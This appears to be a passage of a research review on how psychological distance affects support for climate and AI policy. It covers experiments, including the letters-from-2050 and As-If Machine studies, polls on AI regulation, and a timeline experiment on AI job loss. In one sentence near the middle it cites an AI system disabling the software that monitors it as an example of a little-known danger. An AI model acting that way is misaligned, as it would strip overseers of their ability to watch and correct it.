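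Wang and colleagues tried to change how distant climate change felt by showing 319 students in Perth a video of rainfall shrinking across Western Australia. They varied the dates so that the worst drought fell in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student then received ten $1 coins and could donate any number of them to a conservation charity. Students gave $6.03 on average, with no reliable difference between the versions. Changing the dates did not change how distant climate change felt either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether making it feel closer would affect donations. One possible reason the dates had no effect is that students in 2015 were already living with the 2014 "drought" and may have found it tolerable.

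Bringing a harm closer can also provoke resistance. Keller and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Brügger in which local information made people feel more at risk and more willing to act, but readers also disliked the information, which weakened both effects. In several American studies, conservatives supported action less than liberals did after reading about distant effects, while both groups supported it after reading about nearby ones. Not every study found this pattern, but where it occurs, an average across all participants can hide a change in one group.

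Distance had a clearer effect when people had to choose between policies. Sparkman and colleagues asked 3,587 people in Japan to compare proposals on subjects such as health care and the environment. The proposals differed in several features, including where and when the benefits would arrive. People favoured benefits that were sooner and closer, and the effects of distance in time and place appeared to add up. This fits the prediction from discounting that distance should matter more when people must give up one thing for another. However, the researchers varied the distance of a policy's benefits, while most climate experiments varied the distance of the harm.

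### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee and colleagues tested whether an emotional message would work better than a factual one on American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. A control group read this content as a dry policy report, a second group as a letter from a person living in 2050, and a third as a letter from their own child, which a language model had personalised with the child's name, age, gender and location.

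Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, which included taxes on coal and oil, subsidies for renewable and nuclear energy, a higher income tax and lower military spending. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letter changed support by −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and the child's letter by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). Participants also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a tree-planting charity. Those who read a letter were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to donate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

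Each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more policy support, so a 0.63-point increase in empathy should have raised support by about 0.33 points. The confidence interval rules out an effect that large. Either empathy causes less support than the correlation suggests, or the letters had another effect that cancelled it out.

There is some evidence that the letters' effects offset each other. Parents who read a letter thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 points for the child's. A reader who feels sorry for people in 2050 but has lost hope of helping them may not support a costly package on their behalf. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it explains only part of the shortfall even if one takes the correlations at face value.

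The comparison is weaker because the groups probably lost different shares of their participants. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the main analysis kept the 1,654 who read both scenarios, as the researchers had planned. That left 659 in the control group, 515 who read the stranger's letter and 480 who read the child's. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the control group remained, compared with 64% and 59% of the others. Parents who stayed in the letter groups may have cared more about climate change to begin with, which would tend to exaggerate the letters' benefits. The lack of an effect on policy support is therefore a little more convincing than the increase in empathy.

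The letters also did not change the two kinds of felt distance the researchers measured, which were whether people thought climate change would mostly affect strangers and how uncertain they thought its effects were. All three groups read about the same year. The experiment therefore tested whether feeling more for future people increases support for policy, and the result was discouraging.

Other research has had more success asking participants to write letters themselves. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a large experiment across 63 countries in which writing to future generations was among the most effective ways to raise support for climate policy. Writing may work better than reading because people choose reasons they find convincing, but the letters experiment could not test this because no participants wrote letters.

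### Stories about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with a system that uses language models to help them imagine how an event would unfold in their own lives. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances, and the system used the answers to write the opening. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the system suggested a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

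The first experiment, on science funding, involved 1,007 Americans. One group used a writing system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. A second group read a story from earlier research about a new therapy that cured a girl's cancer. A third group used the same writing system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had the same design with 894 people, but the subject was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life, and the second group's story came from a NATO workshop.

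The table gives the advantage of the personal stories over each alternative, in SD:

| Risk | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts to science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Cuts to science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Attack on satellites | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Attack on satellites | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

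The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. Compared with an expert-written story, however, they changed attitudes more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. Closeness alone evidently does not determine how much attitudes change.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the main reason is that people already had settled views on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to it (3.9% compared with 0.7%). In the first experiment, the views of people who knew little about science funding shifted by 0.32 SD compared with readers of the expert story, while the views of those who knew more hardly shifted. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's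 views were.

The questions also changed between experiments. For science funding, the attitude score combined how much people felt they had benefited from American science over the past decade with what share of federal spending they thought should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Neither is a very direct question about a policy. For satellites, the score used seven sliders about the importance of the issue, spending on it, and willingness to vote against politicians who would cut that spending. Seven related questions usually give a steadier score than two loosely related ones, and an effect measured in standard deviations looks larger when the score is steadier. Better measurement may therefore explain part of the satellite result, though probably not all of a difference this big.

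Closeness in these experiments mostly meant personal relevance. Participants rated, for example, whether they could imagine a risk affecting them and whether it felt relevant to their lives. The researchers did not compare a disaster expected soon with one expected later, so the results don't show what would happen if experts predicted that a harm would come sooner. Participants answered right after the task, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

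### Why closeness may not be the cause

Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied how much the personal story raised closeness by how much more support people expressed when they felt closer. For satellites, the product was 0.24 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story and 0.54 compared with unrelated writing. These estimates do not prove that closeness produced most of the change in attitudes.

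The first number is the difference in closeness between the groups. The story must have caused it, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote a personal story. The second number is a slope that shows only an association, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how close people felt.

Closeness and support could rise together even if closeness had no influence on support. For example, writing about a satellite attack might teach someone that card payments depend on satellites, which could make the risk feel relevant and separately convince them that satellites deserve more money. The researchers also measured both at the same sitting, so support could have influenced closeness instead. A person who has just decided that satellite security is important may conclude that it must be relevant to their life.

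The science funding results show how misleading the product can be. It implied that closeness raised support by 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing, but the total effect was only 0.10 SD. If closeness did contribute 0.33, the stories must have reduced support by about 0.23 SD in some other way. This may have happened to some extent, since a few participants said they became absorbed in their own medical troubles and forgot about funding policy. A simpler possibility is that the 0.33 is too high. The letters from 2050 also had a promising product but no overall effect.

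Ashkinaze and colleagues checked how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the result. For science funding, it would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and support that the analysis left unexplained. For satellites, the threshold was 0.56 or 0.62, depending on the comparison. These thresholds are high, particularly for satellites, but answers to two sets of questions about the same subject can have a lot in common when people give them within minutes of each other. A better test would give everyone the same facts, randomly vary only how personal they seemed, and ask about policy weeks later.

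### When action costs something

The link between seeing a harm as close and supporting action against it weakens further when the action would change people's own habits. Keller and colleagues describe surveys by Fesenfeld and Rinscheid of 4,225 Germans and 4,877 Americans. People who thought climate change was already a serious problem were more likely to favour a general policy to limit it than people who thought it would be serious only later, but they were no more likely to favour policies aimed at meat or petrol cars. In an accompanying experiment, describing the effects of climate change as near or far in time did not change support for either kind of policy.

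Results were similar when real money was involved, though the evidence is limited. Among the Perth students, felt distance had a correlation of −0.36 with how much they said they would sacrifice for the environment, but only −0.22 with how many coins they gave away. A single donation is a noisy measure, and some students may have cared about the climate but not about that charity. The 50-cent decision in the letters experiment has the same weakness.

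Ballot measures involve larger costs and real consequences. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 by about 59% to 41%, although most of the revenue would have paid for cuts in other taxes. Two years later they rejected a carbon fee that would have funded environmental projects, by about 57% to 43%. Both measures would have raised fuel prices soon, while most of the benefits would have come later and elsewhere, so discounting could have contributed to the defeats. But voters could also have disliked the price, distrusted the state with the money or believed the advertising against the measures, and the totals do not show how many no voters were worried about climate change.

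### Choosing a fair comparison for AI

The closest climate equivalent to a poll question about mandatory safety testing is general approval of cutting emissions. Comparing the poll question with a vote on a carbon tax would be unfair, because the question doesn't mention a price. Cutting emissions in general also draws support from people who feel that climate change is near.

Climate change is also less remote than its reputation suggests. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* cites a survey in which 71% of Americans said their community had experienced extreme weather in 2022. Scams and job losses are the AI harms most comparable to such effects, while AI catastrophe is closer to the climate disasters that people expect at the end of the century.

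The climate surveys suggest that people who feel far from AI risk will worry less about it, mostly because they doubt that it will happen or that it will affect people like them. How soon they expect it to happen should matter less. Changing those feelings in an experiment could leave support for rules almost unchanged, as with the letters, or shift it by half a standard deviation or more, as with satellites. AI in general, like science funding, is constantly in the news, so many people may already have made up their minds about it. A specific danger that few have heard of, such as an AI system disabling the software that monitors it, may be more like the attack on satellites, and a vivid story about it could still change what people want done.

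## How closely support for AI rules follows concern about AI

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI. Navigator Research found that the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, including 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Concern is also common in both parties. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow described, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

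These levels do not show that support follows from concern. People may want rules because AI worries them, but they may also want rules for any powerful technology, as they do for aircraft and medicines, without worrying much about it.

### Support among people who like AI

People who use AI a lot worry about it much less than other people do, but are almost as likely to want more regulation. In Navigator Research's poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who used it rarely or never. 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, four points below the public as a whole. Among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

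Support for regulating AI still rises somewhat with worry about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country over the next ten years, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 57% among people who expected as much good as harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. The 40-point gap is substantial but imprecise, because only 7% of the sample, or about 93 people, gave the most optimistic answer. The 43% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

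Pessimism accounts for only part of the demand for rules. If everyone in the survey had answered like the people who expected as much good as harm, the share who thought the government had done too little would have been 57% instead of 65%. Reassuring the public about AI would probably still leave a majority in favour of stricter rules. By Annenberg's second survey, in June and July 2026, the share who expected a negative impact had fallen by two or three points, while the share who thought the government had done too little had risen by about three. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

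Expecting benefits from AI does not seem to reduce people's support for governing it. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 about AI in general and about six uses of it, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but expected benefits did not drive their views on governing it. Similarly, passengers who love flying still want planes inspected. Annenberg's slope is consistent with this finding because its survey asked people to weigh good against harm, so someone who answers "very positive" must expect little harm as well as a lot of benefit.

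### How steep the slope is

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, estimated how steeply support for much stricter measures changes with perceived risk, using the answers of 1,099 American adults to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. To score perceived risk, they averaged each person's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots and AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA, and future generations.

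They measured support for two kinds of policy in the same way. Three statements were about slowing down AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. Three more were about banning the development of smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI (AI able to have experiences).

Bullock and colleagues then compared people who had similar demographics, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. Among such people, someone who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale of perceived risk scored about half a point higher on support for slowing AI down and 0.6 points higher on support for bans (0.49 and 0.59 SD per SD of perceived risk). Adding perceived risk to the regression raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI down and from 20% to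 46% for bans.

Some of the difference between 0.49 and 0.59 may come from people who agree with whatever they read. Agreeing raised a person's score on every risk and ban statement, but lowered it on one of the three statements about slowing AI down, because that statement opposed regulation. Some respondents do seem to have answered this way, since support for regulation that slows AI down averaged 4.90 when the statement favoured it and the equivalent of 4.60 when the statement opposed it.

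Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker link in their seven-country survey, which asked the blander question of whether AI requires regulation. With country, demographics and several attitudes held constant, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points (about 0.39 SD) higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. The two groups probably differed in concern by roughly two SD, so support would be only about 0.2 SD higher for each additional SD of concern.

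Support for regulation was lowest among people who placed themselves exactly midway between risk and opportunity, at 0.21 points below the optimists, so support did not rise steadily with concern. Many people in this middle group may have had no opinion about AI and chosen the middle of both scales. Education, income and age were each linked to support about as strongly as concern was. People with high education scored 0.66 points above people with low education, and people over 65 scored 0.60 points above those under 35. Some of the support for regulation may therefore come from people who follow public affairs closely, whether or not AI frightens them.

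Concern about AI was more clearly linked to what people wanted the rules to achieve. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety proposals over innovation proposals by a wider margin than people who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Worried and unworried people differed less over whether governments or firms should write the rules, and whether the rules should be national or international. A general question about regulation can't show this difference in goals, because people can say yes whether they want rules to promote innovation or to prevent harm.

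### One German survey with two slopes

In a survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, how steeply support for AI rules rose with concern depended on the question. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means the first helps to predict the second. An algorithm searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, within limits the researchers set. For example, no arrow could run from an opinion about AI to a person's age or voting intention.

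In the resulting diagram, fear that AI will become uncontrollable led to opinions about the European Union's planned AI rules, and those opinions led to support for legal requirements on AI. Among people who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed, a difference of 31 points.

On the simpler question of whether there should be any legal requirements for AI, support barely rose with fear. About 90% of respondents said yes, so there was little room for support to be higher among the fearful. Multiplying the published probabilities along the path from fear to support gives about 91% in favour among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful.

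Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variation in opinions about the EU's rules but only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements. By the probabilities they published, however, fear explains only about 9% of the variation between individuals in whether they thought the rules were not strict enough, so the 87.7% seems to be a share of the variation that the network could predict. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so for many of them "not strict enough" may have been little more than another way to express fear.

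### Whether concern is the cause

None of these slopes shows that making people more concerned would make them support more rules. Support for rules could instead lead to concern. Someone who already wants the government to regulate technology companies has a motive to describe the companies' products as dangerous, and may come to believe it.

A third factor could also produce both opinions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that several values were important drivers of attitudes to AI: individualism (the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk, and scepticism about new technology. Bullock and colleagues did not measure these values, but they allowed for politics and trust in AI, which probably capture some of the values' influence.

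Asking about concern and support in the same questionnaire can also inflate the slope, because people's mood and answering habits affect all their replies. Bullock and colleagues checked for this and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the main answers, below the conventional warning level of 50%. They acknowledge that the check is not definitive and that their data cannot test causation.

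In their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals but not how risky people thought AI was. Worried people had a stronger preference for safety, but the experiment can't show that their worry was the reason.

A little evidence comes from people whose concern changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority also rose, to 96%. But the event may have persuaded people of both things separately. The audience was also far from typical, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event, and calling a risk a global priority is not the same as backing a particular law.

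Randomly changing people's beliefs would be a better test. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, researchers planned to randomly assign participants to one of three video conditions, then measure outcomes including their expectations about jobs and their support for AI regulation.

### Fear, hope and whether rules would work

One earlier experiment did randomly change how risky AI seemed, but support for regulation did not rise with perceived risk. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes the study, an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none of them. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or they got out of control.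 One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the last moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three groups of readers supported this more than the control group did, and support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. However, the differences between the three articles could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. If the groups were equal in size, it would probably have missed a true difference of 0.15 SD. The results do suggest that one article can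 raise support about as much as another while raising perceived risk less.

This may be because readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective. They also found the article more credible. Fear still seemed to increase support, since people who felt more fear supported the agency more. A frightening article may therefore gain some support through fear and lose some by making the problem look hopeless, much as the letters from 2050 seem to have done with climate change.

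The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the articles raised support. Johanna randomly assigned the articles, but not how effective people thought regulation would be, so people may have called an agency effective because they liked the idea of one. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the articles could have differed in other ways that mattered. Johanna advises caution about the results and says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

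For a six-month pause on some AI development, by contrast, the fearful article raised support the most. Readers who felt more fear were more in favour, and those who felt more hope were less so. This would make sense if people judge each policy by its purpose. People who think the danger is manageable would then support an agency to manage it but see a pause as unnecessary. A campaign for safety testing might therefore do well to show that testing works, while a campaign for a halt would have more reason to rely on fear.

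### Trust in the people who would write the rules

Labow reports that 39% of American adults trust neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more. Only 31% approve of how President Trump is dealing with it. Yet 66% want more regulation, so support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on trust in politicians.

Distrust seems to affect whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, a third chose a new federal agency, 21% chose AI companies, and 17% trusted none of the options. Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg found no reliable link between trust in government and support for regulating AI across the seven countries they studied, but people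 who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for rules written by governments rather than firms.

In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in governments correlated negatively with wanting to slow AI down (−0.28). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those kinds of trust went with less support for restrictions. But among people who trusted companies and AI to the same degree, trust in government went with more support. In the regression, each additional SD of trust in government went with 0.16 SD more support for slowing AI down and 0.12 SD more support for bans.

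The government scale also measured something closer to efficacy, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the coefficients fell to 0.08 SD for both policies. A single question is a noisier measure, which may account for some of the drop, but the result fits the idea that people care more about whether regulation can work than about whether they trust the regulator in general.

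Trust in AI companies is related to concern about AI. Bullock and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation (SD) of trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 SD less support for slowing AI down. When they controlled for perceived risk, this fell to 0.14 SD, and the link between trust and support for bans disappeared. People who trust the companies may worry less and so see less need for rules, but people who aren't worried may also have no reason to distrust the companies.

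Trust in regulators may even make rules seem less urgent. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with the highest trust in India. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, India had the lowest average support for regulating AI, at 4.77 out of 7 compared with 5.54 in the United Kingdom. One country is very weak evidence, and Indians may be more optimistic about AI. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that more trust in regulators always means more demand for regulation.

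### Whether support is only a reflex

Most of these questions don't ask people to give anything up, so people could be approving by reflex, as they would of rules for almost anything. If so, they should approve of different rules about equally, and their beliefs about AI should hardly affect their support.

Some evidence suggests that people have not thought carefully about the AI rules they support. In the AIMS survey, average support was 4.79 out of 7 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans. A worldwide ban on the largest data centres is far more drastic than a public campaign, and people who had thought about the difference would probably not rate the two so similarly. The CBS News finding that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely casts further doubt on these figures, although a ban on AI that is smarter than humans would leave most current AI alone.

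Other results are hard to explain as reflexive approval. Nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements for AI, but only 32% thought the EU's planned rules were not strict enough, while 49% thought they were appropriate and 11% too strict. People in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment favoured government authority over firms for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. The roughly 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check had, if anything, slightly stronger preferences than the whole sample. If careless approval explained the results, these attentive respondents should have had weaker preferences. The articles in Johanna's experiment also raised support for an AI agency, so at least some people were responding to what they had read.

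People still support AI regulation when surveys name specific rules, which suggests they like more than the word "regulation". The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reported overwhelming support from both parties for a set of federal measures in July 2025, around the time the White House recommended against regulating AI. When every measure is popular, though, such surveys are less useful for showing that people considered each one, because people who approve of any rule by reflex would give the same answers.

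Polls are more informative when people approve of some goals and not others. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed sharply over the environment and competition with other countries, which suggests that they were considering what each goal involved. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters still chose stricter rules when the stated risk was losing the lead in AI.

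## Whether AI harms expected sooner win more support for rules

If people give less weight to distant harms, learning that a harm from AI is coming soon should increase their support for AI policies. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this most directly, in an experiment that gave American adults different dates for the arrival of AI that could replace human workers. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which contains the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, reports that earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for policies to deal with it.

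### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 people into four groups. Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's press release on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), experts in each text predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

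Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also said whether they supported several policies, including job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

People who read a forecast that AI would take jobs by an earlier date were generally no more worried than people given a later date, and no more supportive of retraining, basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same.

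The press release is less precise than the abstract. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that people who read imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than people who read distant ones. It also says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect if nearer dates were more frightening.

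I would be wrong to read much into the 2060 result.

Because three dates were each compared with the control group, there was a more than 10% chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance by luck. A significant result for 2060 but not for 2026 also doesn't show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did, since the two could have had nearly the same effect and fallen on either side of the threshold.

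All of these policies concerned jobs, and none was a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as mandatory safety testing. People may think about timing differently for such rules. A government can introduce a basic income after jobs start to disappear, so someone who expects job losses in 2060 has a sensible reason to wait. Safety testing helps only if it comes before a dangerous system arrives. This suggests that the expected date should affect support for basic income more than support for testing, which makes the null result a little more discouraging for campaigners who stress short timelines. But an imminent catastrophe might frighten people in a way that imminent unemployment does not.

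### How small an effect the experiment could find

A null result is informative only about effects that the experiment was big enough to detect. For a comparison between two groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and the difference is in SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the smallest detectable difference between any two was about 0.16 SD. Between the three forecast groups combined and the control group, it was about 0.13 SD.

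On a yes-or-no question with 60% support, 0.16 SD is about 8 percentage points. If an earlier date raised support by 4 points, the experiment had about a 30% chance of detecting it. Even if the 2026 and 2060 groups had given identical answers on average, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.11 SD, or 5 to 6 points, in each direction.

An 8-point rise in support would be a lot to expect from an earlier date for AI harms. Bullock and colleagues found that each standard deviation (SD) of perceived risk was associated with about half an SD more support for slowing AI down. If that relationship were causal and applied to these policies, an earlier date would have to raise concern by about a third of an SD to raise support by 8 points (0.16 SD).

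Much stronger treatments have had effects of about that size. The personal stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested shifted attitudes to science funding by 0.16 SD compared with an expert-written story (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.32). Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 0.54 SD found for satellite security, but they could easily have missed one of 0.08 SD, half the effect on science funding.

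*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar benchmark from an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, or about 0.14 SD, from 64% in the control group. A study with 610 people per group would miss an effect of that size about a third of the time.

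Menon and Zhang's result is therefore good evidence that announcing an early date for AI harms does not greatly change public opinion, but only weak evidence against a gain of three or four points, which could matter in a close vote.

### Why the dates might have made no difference

People may not have believed the early dates. In March 2024, the 2026 group read that AI that could replace nurses and software engineers was less than three years away. The researchers suggest that the 2060 date may have raised worry because it seemed more credible. People who doubted that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2026 have been right so far, since dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* put American unemployment at a steady 4.1% in September 2026.

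If most people don't believe the date they are given, an experiment could miss even a large effect of timing. For example, if one reader in five accepted an earlier date, and it raised support by 0.5 SD among those readers, the average difference would be 0.10 SD, which the experiment would probably have missed. According to UC Merced, people who read about rapid AI development predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but the forecasts did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses. The drought video that Wang and colleagues showed in Perth had the same problem. Both experiments tested the effect of being told a date, which may be much smaller than the effect of believing it.

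Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn". The small change in expected dates fits this description, but the forecasts did raise worry when the groups were combined. A paragraph in a survey is also a weak test of stubbornness, because someone who isn't moved by it might still respond to a year of news reports or to a colleague losing a job.

The remaining possibility is that people believed the dates well enough but didn't think they mattered. Someone who favours retraining because it seems fair has no obvious reason to favour it less if the job losses come later. Discounting also predicts that timing will make little difference to support when a policy question mentions no price, and under construal level theory a distant date could even make an appealing policy more attractive.

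Support may also have been too high to rise much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the American public already supports worker retraining, as well as broader measures such as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. This could explain part of the result for retraining, which few people have reason to oppose. It is less convincing for limits on automation, and Battiston and colleagues were still able to raise the general demand for intervention.

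The choice of policies may have mattered more. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Retraining and basic income help workers without restricting AI, so support for them may respond least to fear of AI. The videos also showed something AI could already do, so viewers didn't have to rely on a forecast.

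Even a message that raises the general demand for action may do little to raise support for particular policies. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, an optimistic statement about AI reduced the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 points, but slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic statement raised support for these policies by about as much. Perhaps any political statement on the subject makes people feel that something should be done. Taxing robots was an exception, with clearly more support among those who read the pessimistic statement.

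### When people expect AI to cause harm

A message about dates can only bring a harm closer for people who currently expect it to come late. In Sweden, at least, there are not many of them. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 adults between June and October 2024 whether AI would lead to various developments and, if so, when. The table adds up their figures into broader periods:

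| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

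Of the people who expected a major increase in unemployment, about two thirds expected it within ten years. Uncontrollable superintelligence seemed more remote, and about a third of those who expected it thought it was more than twenty years away. For both harms, far more people answered "never" than gave a late date. An announcement that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 would therefore mostly reach people who think it will never arrive. If the announcement changed their minds, it might be because the harm now seemed possible rather than because it seemed sooner.

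People who expected one AI development sooner tended to expect others sooner too. Among those who gave dates for both, the correlation between when they expected AI to do every job and when they expected uncontrollable superintelligence was 0.70. Older people expected superintelligence slightly sooner than younger people did, while people who rated their knowledge of AI highly expected it slightly later.

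The "never" figures are probably too high. Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", so some who had no idea may have chosen "will not". Only a quarter of those invited took part. More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28%), which is strange unless they thought AI could escape human control while still being worse than humans at some jobs. Experts' answers also depend on wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116.

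Americans gave very different answers a year later. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that very few thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. The question's wording may explain part of the difference, since respondents first read that companies such as Google and OpenAI were working on expert-level AI, and the definition of expert-level AI did not require it to do every job.

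The American survey also gives a reason to doubt that people are relaxed about AI they expect to arrive late. Respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer than expert-level AI, yet they were more cautious about it. For superhuman AI, 64% wanted either no development at all or none until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe, compared with 56% for expert-level AI. Superhuman AI is presumably more frightening, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but if the delay reduced people's concern, it didn't reduce it enough to offset the extra danger.

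### What happened as AI advanced

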